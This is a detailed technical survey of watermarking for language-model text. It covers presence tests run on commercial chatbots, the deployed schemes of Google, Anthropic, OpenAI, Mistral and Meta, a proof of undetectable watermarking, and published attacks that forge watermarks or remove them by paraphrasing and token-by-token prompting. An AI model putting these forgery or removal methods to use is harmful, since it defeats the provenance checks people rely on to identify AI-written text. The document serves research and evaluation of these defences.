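The test produces a similarity score, which should be near zero without a watermark. Across nine models, the score averaged 0.03 for unwatermarked text, 0.32 for a basic green list and between 0.25 and 0.81 for the eight schemes tested. This version of the test needed at least 10,000 replies. A simpler version needed 1,000 but could not detect fixed lists.

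With eight keys, counting the inverses, Water-Bag lowered the simpler test's score from 0.42 to 0.03, about the same as for unmarked text. The fuller test's score fell from 0.34 to 0.16, still above the unmarked model's 0.04. The extra secrecy made the watermark less durable. After another model rewrote the texts, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.70 instead of 0.84.

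Gloaguen and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they applied a watermark only after stretches of text with enough entropy. Both their test and the keyholder's detector lost power, but their test lost it faster. They did not test the scheme of Christ and colleagues, which comes with a proof that no efficient test can detect it without the key.

### GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro

In 2024 Gloaguen and colleagues ran their tests on three commercial models. The table gives the p-values, the approximate number of replies, and the cost of each test at OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

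| Test | Replies | Cost | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 9,000 | $2.43 | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed list | 1,000 | $0.28 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache | 150 | $0.10 | 0.51 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

None of these results is evidence of a watermark, and none of the three providers had said that these models carried one. Later, after the green-list test had detected SynthID-Text on an open model, Gloaguen and colleagues tried it on the Gemini 1.5 Flash API. They detected no watermark, consistent with Google DeepMind's statement that it was marking text only on its website and app. They did not test the website, where they would have had to collect the replies by hand, so the tests had never been run on a live watermark that a provider had acknowledged.

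### A repeat on a marked service

*Watermark Claims Under Test* reports runs of the green-list test on Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, when Anthropic listed the model's text as watermarked. The test found no sign of a watermark in any of ten configurations, although one was uninformative because the model almost always chose the same word. Sample size probably doesn't explain the result, since the runs used 5 to 13 replies per cell, and three per cell had been enough to detect SynthID-Text on a small open model.

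One possible explanation is the record of past contexts, which also exposes cached schemes. SynthID-Text leaves a choice unmarked if its context is already in the record. In the public software, the record starts empty for each reply, but a provider could also enter the contexts in the user's prompt. The green-list test has the model copy digits from the prompt, so the software would then treat them as already seen and leave the next choice unmarked. On the open model, this change lowered the test statistic from 9 to 1, the same as with no watermark. Collecting more replies would not help, because that choice would carry no signal. Whether Claude's watermark works this way is unknown.

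A redesigned test had the model assemble the digits itself instead of copying them. On Fable, the share of replies using the most common word varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. It varied by 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, two Claude models not yet listed as watermarked. The planned test statistic was significant, but Claude refused 44 per cent of the requests, and did so far more often for some digits than for others. Under the rules set in advance, these refusals made the result inconclusive.

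By November, Anthropic listed the other two models as watermarked, and the study repeated the same prompts. Sonnet 5's variation rose from 12 points to 47, in a pattern much like Fable's, and it refused nothing. Haiku 4.5 still showed no clear effect. Sonnet 5's change is better evidence of a watermark than the original difference between models. An unwatermarked open model had varied by 59 points on the same test because it preferred certain words after certain digits, but such a preference would not normally appear between September and November in an otherwise unchanged model. Anthropic does not say whether anything else about the service changed.

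The study did not try the fixed-list or cache tests, and no published repeat of either on a marked service appears to exist.

### What a negative result rules out

A negative result is evidence only against watermarks that the test could have detected. The green-list test can detect a watermark only if the watermark is active where the model chooses between the words, the digit string covers the whole watermark context, and the keys stay stable across queries. The model must also give more than one of the words a substantial probability.

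The watermark must also be strong enough for the green-list test to detect. More replies don't remove this limit, because the test's threshold depends on how much the model's preferences vary within the grid, and more replies don't reduce that variation. On the open model, the weakest setting of SynthID-Text went undetected in 93 per cent of trials with 100 replies per cell and in 87 per cent with 1,000. At the next setting up, ten replies per cell were enough to detect the watermark in every trial.

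A simple calculation shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose an observer thinks a service has a 50 per cent chance of being watermarked, and the test catches 90 per cent of watermarks and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of unmarked services. A negative result then lowers that chance to about 10 per cent. But if only half of the schemes the provider might be using are of a kind the test can detect, the same result lowers it only to about 36 per cent. Nobody outside the companies could say what that share was for the 2024 runs.

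### Testing after the announcement

Gloaguen and colleagues noted that people need to know a watermark exists before they can forge it or use its own rules to remove it. Others who learn of it might switch to an unmarked model. Liu and colleagues expected some providers to keep their watermarks secret for similar reasons.

Anthropic's announcement in August 2026 tested the second concern. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) says the business press reported that users were cancelling subscriptions in protest. A tool advertised as removing the watermark gained more than ten thousand stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

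Outsiders no longer need a test to learn that Claude has a watermark, but Anthropic has not disclosed the context length, the number of keys or how the system treats repeated contexts. *Watermark Claims Under Test* found only an upper limit of fourteen tokens for the context length. That limit holds only if the shift on Fable comes from a watermark and the study correctly inferred how Claude splits numbers into tokens.

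Presence tests can also help check a provider's claims. Nemecek and colleagues argue that experiments with the public version of SynthID-Text reveal little about a particular service, because its provider may use different settings or switch the watermark off where the model has little choice of words. No provider discloses whether it does this. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) reported on November 20 that most people still had no way to test text for Claude's watermark. A presence test can't check a given text either, but it can provide evidence that watermarking has begun on a particular model, as the repeated runs on Sonnet 5 did.

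Even then, the evidence comes from a model choosing freely between a few words, which is close to ideal for a watermark, so it doesn't show that the service also watermarks the code it writes. When Nemecek and colleagues tested SynthID-Text on two open models, 25 to 31 per cent of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

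## Watermarks in deployed chatbots: Gemini, Claude and others

Four companies have deployed text watermarks or begun to. Three of them (Google, Anthropic and Mistral) use distortion-free designs, which researchers have had to test separately from green-list designs.

### Who marks text, and since when

Google was the first to watermark the text of a deployed chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, October 2024) described SynthID-Text and reported that it was already watermarking Gemini's responses. Before adopting it, Google had sent a random share of live queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01 per cent and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 per cent, neither of which was statistically significant.

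Anthropic followed in August 2026 with what it calls "a version of" the same method. Its current list of watermarked models runs from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Unlike Google's watermark as of 2024, Anthropic's also covers the programming interface (API) and most cloud partners' services, where software can send thousands of queries, and it applies worldwide.

OpenAI announced its approach on October 5, 2026, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. The method is called textGrain, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that API customers could switch it on immediately. ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex were to start marking text in the EU within weeks.

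Mistral released its marking feature on December 2, 2026. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* says that marking is always on in Vibe, its chat product, even when Vibe runs another company's model. API customers have to switch it on. The feature builds on a new method, which Mistral described the same day in *Keyrings and TextOrca*.

Meta has published a watermark design and its code in *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), but does not appear to have announced that any of its products uses the watermark.

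| Company | Method | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | In service in Gemini since 2024 |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | In service since August 2026, with older models added since |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Optional in the API since October 2026; rollout to ChatGPT and Codex announced for the EU |
| Mistral | Builds on Keyrings | In service since December 2, 2026; optional in the API |
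| Meta | TextSeal | Published, with no announced use |

### Gumbel-max sampling

TextSeal and Keyrings both build on Gumbel-max sampling, the method that Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022. For each candidate token v, a pseudorandom function combines the key, the preceding tokens and the candidate itself into a number R_v between 0 and 1. The sampler then picks the token with the largest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

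where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose that three words can follow "The weather today was cold and", and that the key produces these numbers:

| Word | p_v | R_v | R_v^(1/p_v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| grey | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

The sampler picks "grey". After different preceding words, the key would give three different numbers and perhaps a different winner.

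Taking logarithms shows why the formula preserves the model's probabilities. The token with the largest R_v^(1/p_v) is also the one with the smallest −ln(R_v)/p_v. If R_v is uniformly random, this quantity behaves like the waiting time for an event that occurs at an average rate of p_v. When several such events are independent, each event's probability of happening first is proportional to its rate. The rates add to 1, so token v is selected with probability exactly p_v.

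The detector recomputes R for each token in a text and adds up −ln(1 − R). In unmarked text each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens should score about 200, with a standard deviation of √200, or about 14. Marked text scores higher because the sampler favours tokens with a large R. If the sampler always chose between two equally likely tokens, the average is 1.5 and the total about 300. If one token had nearly all the probability at each step, the average stays close to 1 and the text shows almost no sign of the watermark.

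With Gumbel-max, the earlier example would produce ten identical answers, not just ten identical words, because no randomness is left once the provider fixes the key. Sander and colleagues add that a watermarked model can get stuck in a loop, because a phrase that recurs within a reply leads to the same next word each time.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text leaves the choice of each token partly to real chance. The sampler draws candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and puts them through a knockout tournament. Each round has its own pseudorandom scoring function, which uses the key and the preceding tokens to give every candidate a 0 or a 1. The higher-scoring token in each pair advances, and the sampler breaks ties at random.

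A two-round tournament needs four candidates. Suppose the draws are "overcast", "grey", "overcast" and "windy", and that only "grey" scores 1 in the first round. In the first pair, "grey" beats "overcast". In the second, "overcast" and "windy" tie, and a coin toss picks "overcast". The second round uses new scores. "Grey" gets 1 and "overcast" gets 0, so the model writes "grey". The detector can recompute both scores for "grey" without knowledge of the other candidates, and their average is 1, whereas words chosen without the key average 0.5.

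With two competitors per match, one round changes a token's probability from p(v) to

p(v) · (1 + g(v) − G)

where g(v) is the token's score and G is the total probability of all tokens that score 1. If two words are equally likely and only one scores 1, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. If both get the same score, nothing changes. Over all keys the gains and losses cancel, which makes the method distortion-free for a single token. Dathathri and colleagues also describe a stronger setting with more than two competitors per match, in which the changes no longer cancel.

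For any one key, the tournament tilts the probabilities much as a green list does, but the size of the tilt varies from context to context. A second round starts from 0.75 and 0.25. It raises the first word's probability to 0.94 if only that word scores 1, or lowers it to 0.56 if only the other word does. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. With that many rounds, by the formula above, two replies that face the same even choice in the same context agree at least nine times in ten, compared with half the time without a watermark.

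Later rounds add less signal because earlier rounds have already settled most of the choice. With two equally likely words, the first round raises the winner's average score from 0.5 to 0.625, while the thirtieth raises it to less than 0.53. A detector that averages all the scores therefore takes in as much noise from the last round as from the first, but much less signal. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) proves that this average is vulnerable to added rounds and uses that weakness to build a "layer inflation" attack. It also proves that a Bayesian score, the alternative in the original design, copes better with additional rounds. The attack interferes with the keyholder's detector but does not help an outsider learn the rule.

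### Skipping repeated contexts

SynthID-Text uses repeated-context masking, also called caching, as described earlier. The sampler keeps a record of the contexts it has marked, and when one recurs, it leaves the next token unmarked.

A setting called K controls how long the sampler keeps the record. With K = 1, which Dathathri and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the sampler clears the record after every reply. This makes each whole reply distortion-free, but the guarantee doesn't extend across replies, so ten people who ask the same question still get choices made with the same scores. A larger K extends the guarantee to K replies taken together, but leaves more words unmarked and takes more computation.

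Masking also makes presence tests more demanding. Gloaguen and colleagues normally need only an upper estimate of the context length for their green-list test. For SynthID-Text, they need the exact length, because an overestimate causes a repeat that switches off the watermark at the choice being measured.

### Forging SynthID-Text

In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich ran their group's earlier attacks against SynthID-Text. Two of them had also carried out the original stealing study there. Gemini's app and website were unsuitable for thousands of similar queries, so the researchers watermarked a Llama 2 model themselves, using the default settings from Google's paper. The green-list presence test consistently detected the watermark.

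To test forgery, they trained their copying method on 30,000 answers of 800 tokens and had a different model write the forged texts, which averaged about 450 tokens. They judged success by the stealing study's test, which requires good text quality and a false positive rate of one in 1,000. They started from a green list and added the features of SynthID-Text one at a time.

| Watermark | Answers collected | Forgeries accepted |
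|---|---|---|
| Green list with a three-token context | 30,000 | 82% |
| Green list with a longer context | 30,000 | 15% |
| Longer context and tournament sampling | 30,000 | 9% |
| The same with masking (SynthID-Text) | 30,000 | 4% |
| SynthID-Text | 90,000 | 15% |
| SynthID-Text with the Bayesian detector | 90,000 | 5% |

Most of the protection comes from the longer context, which any green list could use. Tournament sampling matters more when the context is short. Adding it directly to the three-token green list cut forgery from 82 to 30 per cent. Jovanović and colleagues suspect this is because their method assumes the watermark favours all green tokens equally, whereas a tournament favours some much more than others. Masking removes part of the signal from the collected answers, so the forger learns less from each one.

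The last two rows show how much the 4 per cent success rate depends on the attacker's budget and the provider's detector. Tripling the number of answers nearly quadrupled it, and 90,000 answers would cost only about $126 at the prices in the original stealing study. The Bayesian detector undid most of that gain. It is trained to recognise watermarked responses from one particular model, so a forgery written by another model can fail even if it imitates the watermark well.

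The attack was also built for green lists and not adapted to tournaments, so its low success rate is weak evidence of security. The ETH group listed tailored attacks, larger budgets and training a model on watermarked text as open questions. They did find that the forgeries left the same kind of statistical traces as forged green-list text.

### Two newer attacks

In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) took up the suggestion of training a model. They relied on radioactivity, an effect in which a model trained on watermarked text picks up part of the watermark. They trained a small "student" model on about 10,000 answers from a watermarked Llama model and compared its token scores before and after training to estimate what the watermark had added. They then applied this estimate to an unwatermarked model as it generated text.

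On creative-writing prompts, the SynthID-Text detector accepted 80 to 87 per cent of the forgeries at a nominal false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. It accepted 32 to 36 per cent when the method used training alone, without the extraction step. But on prompts asking for book reports, it accepted only 8 per cent of the full method's forgeries with one model and 1 per cent with another, about the same as for text from models never exposed to the watermark. The book-report results contradict An and colleagues' conclusion that their method has a "universal ability" to learn such patterns.

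The detector in these tests also produced more false positives than its nominal rate of 0.1 per cent. It flagged 2 per cent of one unmarked model's creative writing and 10 per cent of another's. The student's 80 per cent is far above both figures, so it had clearly learned something about the watermark, but it is uncertain how much of that 80 per cent a properly calibrated detector would still flag.

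In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) improved on the frequency counting used in the original stealing study. A forger who doesn't know which preceding tokens matter to the watermark has to guess. Their method, Adaptive Stealing, prepares a separate copy of the watermark for each possible guess and chooses among the copies at every word. They collected 10,000 watermarked texts each from OPT 2.7B and Llama 3 8B, and had a third model write 200-token forgeries.

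The detector accepted 36 to 48 per cent of these forgeries for a green list at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, compared with 6 to 19 per cent for the older method. It accepted only 4 to 13 per cent for SynthID-Text, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for the older method.

### Why the success rates differ

The results for SynthID-Text range from 1 to 87 per cent, and the studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

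| Study | Marked model | Answers collected | False positive rate | Forgeries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jovanović and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 30,000 | 0.1% | 4% |
| Jovanović and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 90,000 | 0.1% | 5–15%, depending on the detector |
| Zhang and colleagues | OPT 2.7B, Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 1% | 4–13% |
| An and colleagues, creative writing | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | about 10,000 | 0.1% (nominal) | 80–87% |
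| An and colleagues, book reports | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B | about 10,000 | 0.1% (nominal) | 1–8% |

Context length probably matters most. Dathathri and colleagues used four preceding tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^20 possible contexts of that length. The main text of *DITTO* does not give the context length for its SynthID-Text experiments. *DITTO* takes its extraction step from *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), which reports a SynthID-Text result for a context of at most two tokens. If An and colleagues used a similarly short context, their student had far fewer patterns to learn than the ETH group's forger, and the high figure would not apply to the default setting.

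Zhang and colleagues measured how context length affects the forging of green lists in which a single earlier token determines the colours. The probability that a forged text scored higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.86 and 0.91 when the deciding token was one, two or three places back, and 0.61 when it was four places back. Part of this drop reflects the forger's choice of window, because the copies covered only three preceding tokens and so missed the deciding token in the last case. A forger who looked further back might do better. SynthID-Text is also harder to forge than these green lists because it combines all four tokens, so the forger can't pool contexts that share only one of them.

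The detection signal also grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so it is 1.5 times as strong for a 450-token forgery as for a 200-token forgery with an equally strong watermark. Zhang and colleagues tested short forgeries with a more lenient detector. The ETH group used longer texts and a stricter detector, and counted a forgery as successful only if the text was also of good quality. *DITTO* measured quality but did not make it a condition of success.

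Three groups have run the older stealing method against green lists, and their results show how large such effects can be. Its inventors reported success rates above 80 per cent with 30,000 answers, while An and colleagues measured 4 to 28 per cent and Zhang and colleagues 6 to 19 per cent. A success rate for forging a watermark therefore means little without the settings used to measure it.

### Removal

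SynthID-Text is much easier to remove than to forge. The ETH group used an ordinary paraphrasing model to rewrite marked texts of about 1,000 tokens, without using any information about the watermark. In more than 90 per cent of cases, the rewrite kept the meaning and the detector no longer flagged it. The same paraphraser had succeeded only 2 and 26 per cent of the time against two green-list watermarks. When the group also used a stolen copy of the watermark, the success rate against SynthID-Text rose to nearly 100 per cent.

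The long context is again the main cause, because one changed word spoils the scores of the next four tokens. Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness with other models. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent caught only 7 to 19 per cent of SynthID-Text passages after plain paraphrasing, and 1 to 4 per cent after paraphrasing guided by Adaptive Stealing.

*Vaporizer* (2026) reports a lower removal rate than these results, mainly because it defines removal more strictly. Its best paraphrasing attack removed the SynthID-Text watermark from only 14 per cent of samples, but it counts a watermark as removed only if the text's average score falls below 0.5. About half of all texts that never had a watermark would score higher than that. For a text of 200 tokens and 30 rounds, a detector with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 needs a threshold of about 0.52, so it would not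 flag a text that scores 0.51, which *Vaporizer* still counts as watermarked.

Editing quickly weakens OpenAI's watermark too. Rijo reports that the detector catches about 80 per cent of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1 per cent, but only 17 per cent after someone changes a quarter of the words. Anthropic says only that light editing probably won't remove Claude's watermark completely and that replacing every word will. None of the published removal rates was measured on Claude.

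### Several keys

TextSeal and Keyrings use additional keys to avoid identical replies. TextSeal has two keys, and before each token the sampler picks one at random and applies Gumbel-max with it. The setting α is the probability of picking the second key, so α = 0 gives the single-key scheme and α = 0.5 makes both keys equally likely.

Using two keys instead of one adds variety, as a choice between two equally likely words shows. Without a watermark, two replies match half the time, and with a single key they always match. With two keys used equally often, two replies share a key half the time and therefore match. The rest of the time they use different keys and match by chance half the time, so they match 75 per cent of the time overall.

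This variety reduces detection power somewhat. The detector has no record of which key produced which token, so it computes both scores and takes a weighted average, even though one of the two is always noise. If the keys are used equally and nothing else is improved, a text has to be about twice as long to give the same certainty as with one key. Sander and colleagues recover part of this loss by giving more weight to tokens for which there were several plausible options. They use a second, smaller model to estimate which tokens those are.

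Keyrings changes keys between requests. The provider holds L keyrings of m keys each, and the sampler secretly picks one keyring for each request. Mistral's published comparison uses up to 64 keyrings. If all 64 are equally likely to be picked, two people who send the same prompt get the same keyring about 1.6 per cent of the time. An optional step mixes some true randomness into the keyed numbers to make outputs more varied. At 256 tokens and a target false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, Mistral reports detection rates of 91 to 95 per cent, higher than those of SynthID-Text, textGrain and a later version of TextSeal with a similar loss of variety. Mistral has also had the method's guarantees checked in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

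Neither company presents its extra keys as a defence against theft or lists resistance to theft among its main results. Both rely on a pseudorandom function, which does not protect choices that the outputs have already revealed.

The multi-key defence that Aremu and colleagues tested on green lists depended largely on a detector that rejects any text matching more than one key. TextSeal cannot use that rule, because every genuine text matches both of its keys. A forger who copies the mixture therefore copies the pattern the detector looks for. Keyrings is closer to the defence Aremu and colleagues tested, since each reply uses a single hidden keyring and the replies a forger collects would mix many keyrings. It is an open question whether that would stop a forger who managed to sort the replies by keyring.

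Sander and colleagues advertise another property that helps forgers. TextSeal is "radioactive", meaning that models trained on watermarked text inherit the watermark, so Meta could detect that someone had trained a model on its outputs without permission. The first step of *DITTO* relies on the same inheritance, so a watermark that passes more strongly to student models helps forgers as well as owners trying to prove copying.

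### No published copy from a live service

Nobody appears to have published a recovered key or a working copy for Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT or Mistral's Vibe. All the forgeries described above imitate watermarks that the researchers themselves had added to open models, usually with public software. For live services, published work has reached only the first two levels of exposure, with evidence that Claude's watermark exists and a tentative upper limit on its context length.

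This absence is only modest evidence that the live watermarks are secure. Gemini's was hard to study because Google marked only text from the website and app. Anthropic's has been available through an API for four months, and Mistral's for three days. Someone who wanted to forge text in secret would also have no reason to publish.

Researchers also can't confirm a forgery without the provider's detector. When they test their own models, they hold the key and can run the detector as often as they like. Anthropic offers its detector only in a private preview, to regulators, journalists, independent researchers and some other organisations that apply for access. Mistral opened a public detection page on the day it announced its watermark.

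## Watermarks proved undetectable without the key

Experiments can't show that a watermark is secure, because someone may later find a better attack. In 2023 Christ and colleagues designed the first watermark for language models with a proof that no feasible attack can detect it without the key. The paper, which they presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2024, reports no experiments.

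### A game with two boxes

The definition of undetectability describes a game. An outsider faces two boxes that answer prompts. The first always contains the original model. The second contains either the original model again or the watermarked one, and the outsider has to work out which. The outsider may send any prompts to either box, choose each prompt after seeing earlier answers, and know everything about the scheme except the key. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient outsider D satisfies

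|Pr[D answers "marked" when the second box is marked] − Pr[D answers "marked" when it is unmarked]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, a number the provider chooses that sets the length of the key, among other things. "Efficient" means the outsider's running time, and therefore the number of prompts, grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. The term negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ, as 2^−λ does.

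The outsider's advantage is the difference between the two probabilities. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0. Suppose an outsider tests the two-word rule for "overcast" and "grey" by asking ten times and answering "marked" if all ten words match. The advantage is then 1 − 1/512, or about 0.998.

An undetectable watermark can't noticeably lower the quality of the text, because any drop that an efficient test could measure would distinguish watermarked text from unwatermarked text. For the same reason, no one without the key can efficiently build a working copy of the rule, since a copy that predicted the model's picks better than the model's own probabilities do would also distinguish the two. This holds even if the provider has announced the watermark.

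Wang and Shang define "distortion-free" with a similar game in which the outsider sees only one text that may be watermarked. They conclude that an outsider who can send many queries can detect the green list, Aaronson's scheme and the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues.

### The opening of a response as its serial number

The construction works on bits instead of tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to number them all. The model's probabilities for tokens determine a probability for each bit. To choose a bit, the sampler takes a number u between 0 and 1. It writes a 1 if u is no greater than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

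If the provider prepares a secret list of random u's, a single response follows the model's own probabilities exactly, and the provider can later compare the bits with the list. But a second response would reuse the same numbers, so each response needs its own serial number, which the key can turn into a fresh series of u's. If the provider used a counter, the detector would have to try every value so far. A random serial number would have to reach the detector somehow, and printing it in the text would reveal the watermark.

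Christ and colleagues use the opening of the response itself, which is already random if the model had real choices there. The sampler works as follows:

1. It begins with ordinary random sampling. For each bit it writes, it adds −log₂ p to a running total, where p is the probability that the model gave to that bit. A bit with even odds adds 1, a bit with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.15, and a certain bit adds nothing.
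2. When the total reaches λ, it stores everything written so far as the serial number r.
3. For each later bit, it feeds r and the bit's position i into a pseudorandom function with the secret key. The result is the u that decides the bit.

The running total is the text's empirical entropy, roughly the number of random coin tosses it took to produce this particular text. With λ = 80 and an average of 2 bits per token, the watermark would begin after about 40 tokens. If the total never reaches λ, the whole response is unmarked.

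In a second version of the scheme, each stretch of text that accumulates enough entropy becomes the serial number for the next stretch. The detector can therefore recognise a long enough excerpt even if the text's opening is missing.

### The detector's score

The detector recomputes u for every bit, then adds ln(1/u) to a running total if the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. Each bit adds 1 on average in text written without the key and 1 + H·ln 2 in marked text, where H is the bit's entropy. The average is higher in marked text because the sampler writes a 1 only when u is small and a 0 only when u is large. A marked bit with even odds adds 1.69 on average, and a nearly certain one adds barely more than 1.

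The detector needs neither the prompt nor the model. It doesn't know where the opening ended, so it tries every possible end point. It flags the text if the n bits after any of these points score more than

n + λ√n

In unmarked text the score has a standard deviation of √n, so the cut-off is λ standard deviations above the average. With λ = 80, this is 20 times the four standard deviations that green-list detectors typically use.

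Such a strict cut-off practically rules out false alarms, but it also requires a lot of entropy. The proof guarantees detection for a text of L bits if its empirical entropy is at least (4/ln 2)·λ·√L, which is about 462·√L when λ = 80. A response of 1,000 tokens has 17,000 bits and would need an entropy of about 60,000, more than three times what it would have if every bit were a fair coin toss. A provider could lower the cut-off and accept more false alarms. In the basic version this wouldn't affect undetectability, because the sampler doesn't use the cut-off.

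Christ and colleagues also describe a simpler scheme that needs only 6λ bits of entropy (480 bits when λ = 80), however long the text is. The sampler generates whole responses until a keyed function of the text returns b zeros, and the detector checks for those zeros. With b = 10, each marked response takes about 1,000 attempts, and the detector wrongly flags one unmarked text in 1,024. Later work on pseudorandom codes took up the open question of whether an efficient scheme with practically no false alarms could need less entropy.

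### Why nobody can tell the boxes apart

The proof begins by replacing the pseudorandom function with a truly random one, which returns an independent random number for every new input and the same number whenever an input recurs. If this change made the outsider noticeably better or worse at the game, the outsider and the sampler together would form an efficient test for telling the pseudorandom function from a random one, and by definition no such test exists. The proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist. This is equivalent to assuming that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

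With a truly random function, every new input gives a fresh u, and the bit is 1 with exactly the model's probability. The marked model can then behave differently from the original only if an input recurs. Each bit in a response has a different position, so an input can recur only if two responses have the same opening r.

The sampler ends an opening only when the probabilities of its bits multiply to 2^−λ or less. Whatever the prompt, a new response therefore has at most a 2^−λ chance of repeating any particular earlier opening. For response number t there are at most t − 1 earlier openings, so its chance of repeating one is at most (t − 1)·2^−λ. Adding this up over q responses gives

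q(q − 1)/2 · 2^−λ

For a million responses, q(q − 1)/2 is about 5 × 10^11, or 2^39. With λ = 80, the chance of any repeat is at most about 2^−41, or one in 2.4 trillion. The outsider's total advantage is at most this chance plus the advantage the same effort would give against the pseudorandom function.

The bound grows with the square of the number of responses. With 80 bits, an outsider who saw a trillion responses would have up to a 41 per cent chance of seeing a repeat, which would leave little margin of safety against anyone able to collect that many. With λ = 128, the chance for a trillion responses is below one in 600 trillion.

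Clever prompts don't help an outsider detect the watermark. Asking the model to recite a fixed passage can force the same opening every time, but predictable bits add almost nothing to the running total. The sampler therefore continues with ordinary random sampling until the model has made enough unpredictable choices.

A proof that a watermark is undetectable has to assume that the outsider's computing power is limited. Christ and colleagues prove that an outsider with unlimited computing time could detect any watermark that has few false alarms and marks a reasonable share of responses. The outsider would collect a moderate number of responses and try every possible key on them. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, too many to try in practice.

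### Why a short context fails

The first step of the proof works for green lists, Gumbel-max sampling and SynthID-Text, which also use a pseudorandom function. The second step fails for them because the function's input is only the last few tokens.

Four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 have at most 66 bits of entropy, and only if every token is equally likely. Four tokens of ordinary text have much less. At 3 bits per token, they have 12 bits, and a context would typically first repeat after about 80 tokens. SynthID-Text keeps a record of past contexts, but it usually handles repeats only within a single reply.

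An outsider can also force the context to repeat instead of waiting for a chance repeat. The presence tests of Gloaguen and colleagues do this by having the model write the same digits before each choice. A longer context wouldn't solve the problem, since a prompt can dictate thirty tokens as easily as four. The 2023 scheme avoids it by measuring the entropy of the text rather than counting tokens.

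The same calculation explains why replies repeat early in the scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, where a random starting point in a list of 256 positions provides only 8 bits of randomness. With 80 bits, the first repeat would typically come after more than a trillion queries.

### Keys, side channels and predictable text

The theorem guarantees that the watermark is undetectable only while the key stays secret. Anyone who obtains the key can run the detector on both boxes and win the game. Christ and colleagues note that a provider could even publish the key so that everyone can check texts for the watermark. The text would still be as good as before for any use that doesn't involve the key. The game also gives the outsider no access to a detector, whereas a public checking service would.

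The outsider in the game sees only text, not response times, error messages or server logs. For instance, the sampler starts calling the keyed function only when the running total reaches λ, so a measurable delay at that point could reveal the watermark without contradicting the theorem. The proof also assumes that the opening is truly random. A faulty random number generator that kept producing the same openings would bring back the repeats that the proof excludes.

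Short or predictable answers carry no watermark, and no other undetectable scheme can do much better. If a scheme marks a noticeable share of responses with t bits of entropy or less, an outsider can detect the watermark with on the order of 2^t queries. There are at most 2^t such responses to any one prompt, so the outsider can estimate how often each one appears and compare the watermarked and unwatermarked models. 2^t is about 1,000 for a response with 10 bits of entropy and about 10^24 for one with 80 bits.

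### Removal

An undetectable watermark can still be fragile. In the basic version of the 2023 scheme, changing one word in the opening changes the serial number, so the detector computes the wrong u for every later bit. In the version that renews its serial number, the watermark survives as long as one long stretch with enough entropy is left unchanged. Christ and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing or replacing words may remove the watermark.

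They also prove that anyone can get unmarked text from any undetectable scheme if the service lets users fix the beginning of a response. The user requests the text one token at a time, each time supplying everything written so far. The first token of each response has to follow the model's probabilities almost exactly, because otherwise an outsider could detect the watermark from first tokens alone. A text made only of first tokens therefore carries no mark. At GPT-4's 2023 prices, this method would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token response from $0.48 to about $960.

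In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result that applies to all watermarks, whether or not they can be detected without the key. They call a watermark "strong" if no efficient attacker can erase it without significantly reducing quality, and they show that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The attacker must also be able to make small random changes that often preserve quality and that can eventually lead from any good answer to practically any other.

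The attacker changes a few words, keeps the change if the quality hasn't dropped, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random draw from all good answers to the prompt. A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of those answers, so it almost certainly won't flag the final text. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or which watermarking scheme was used. The final text can also differ in meaning from the original. If the prompt asked for an essay, any essay that would earn the same grade will do.

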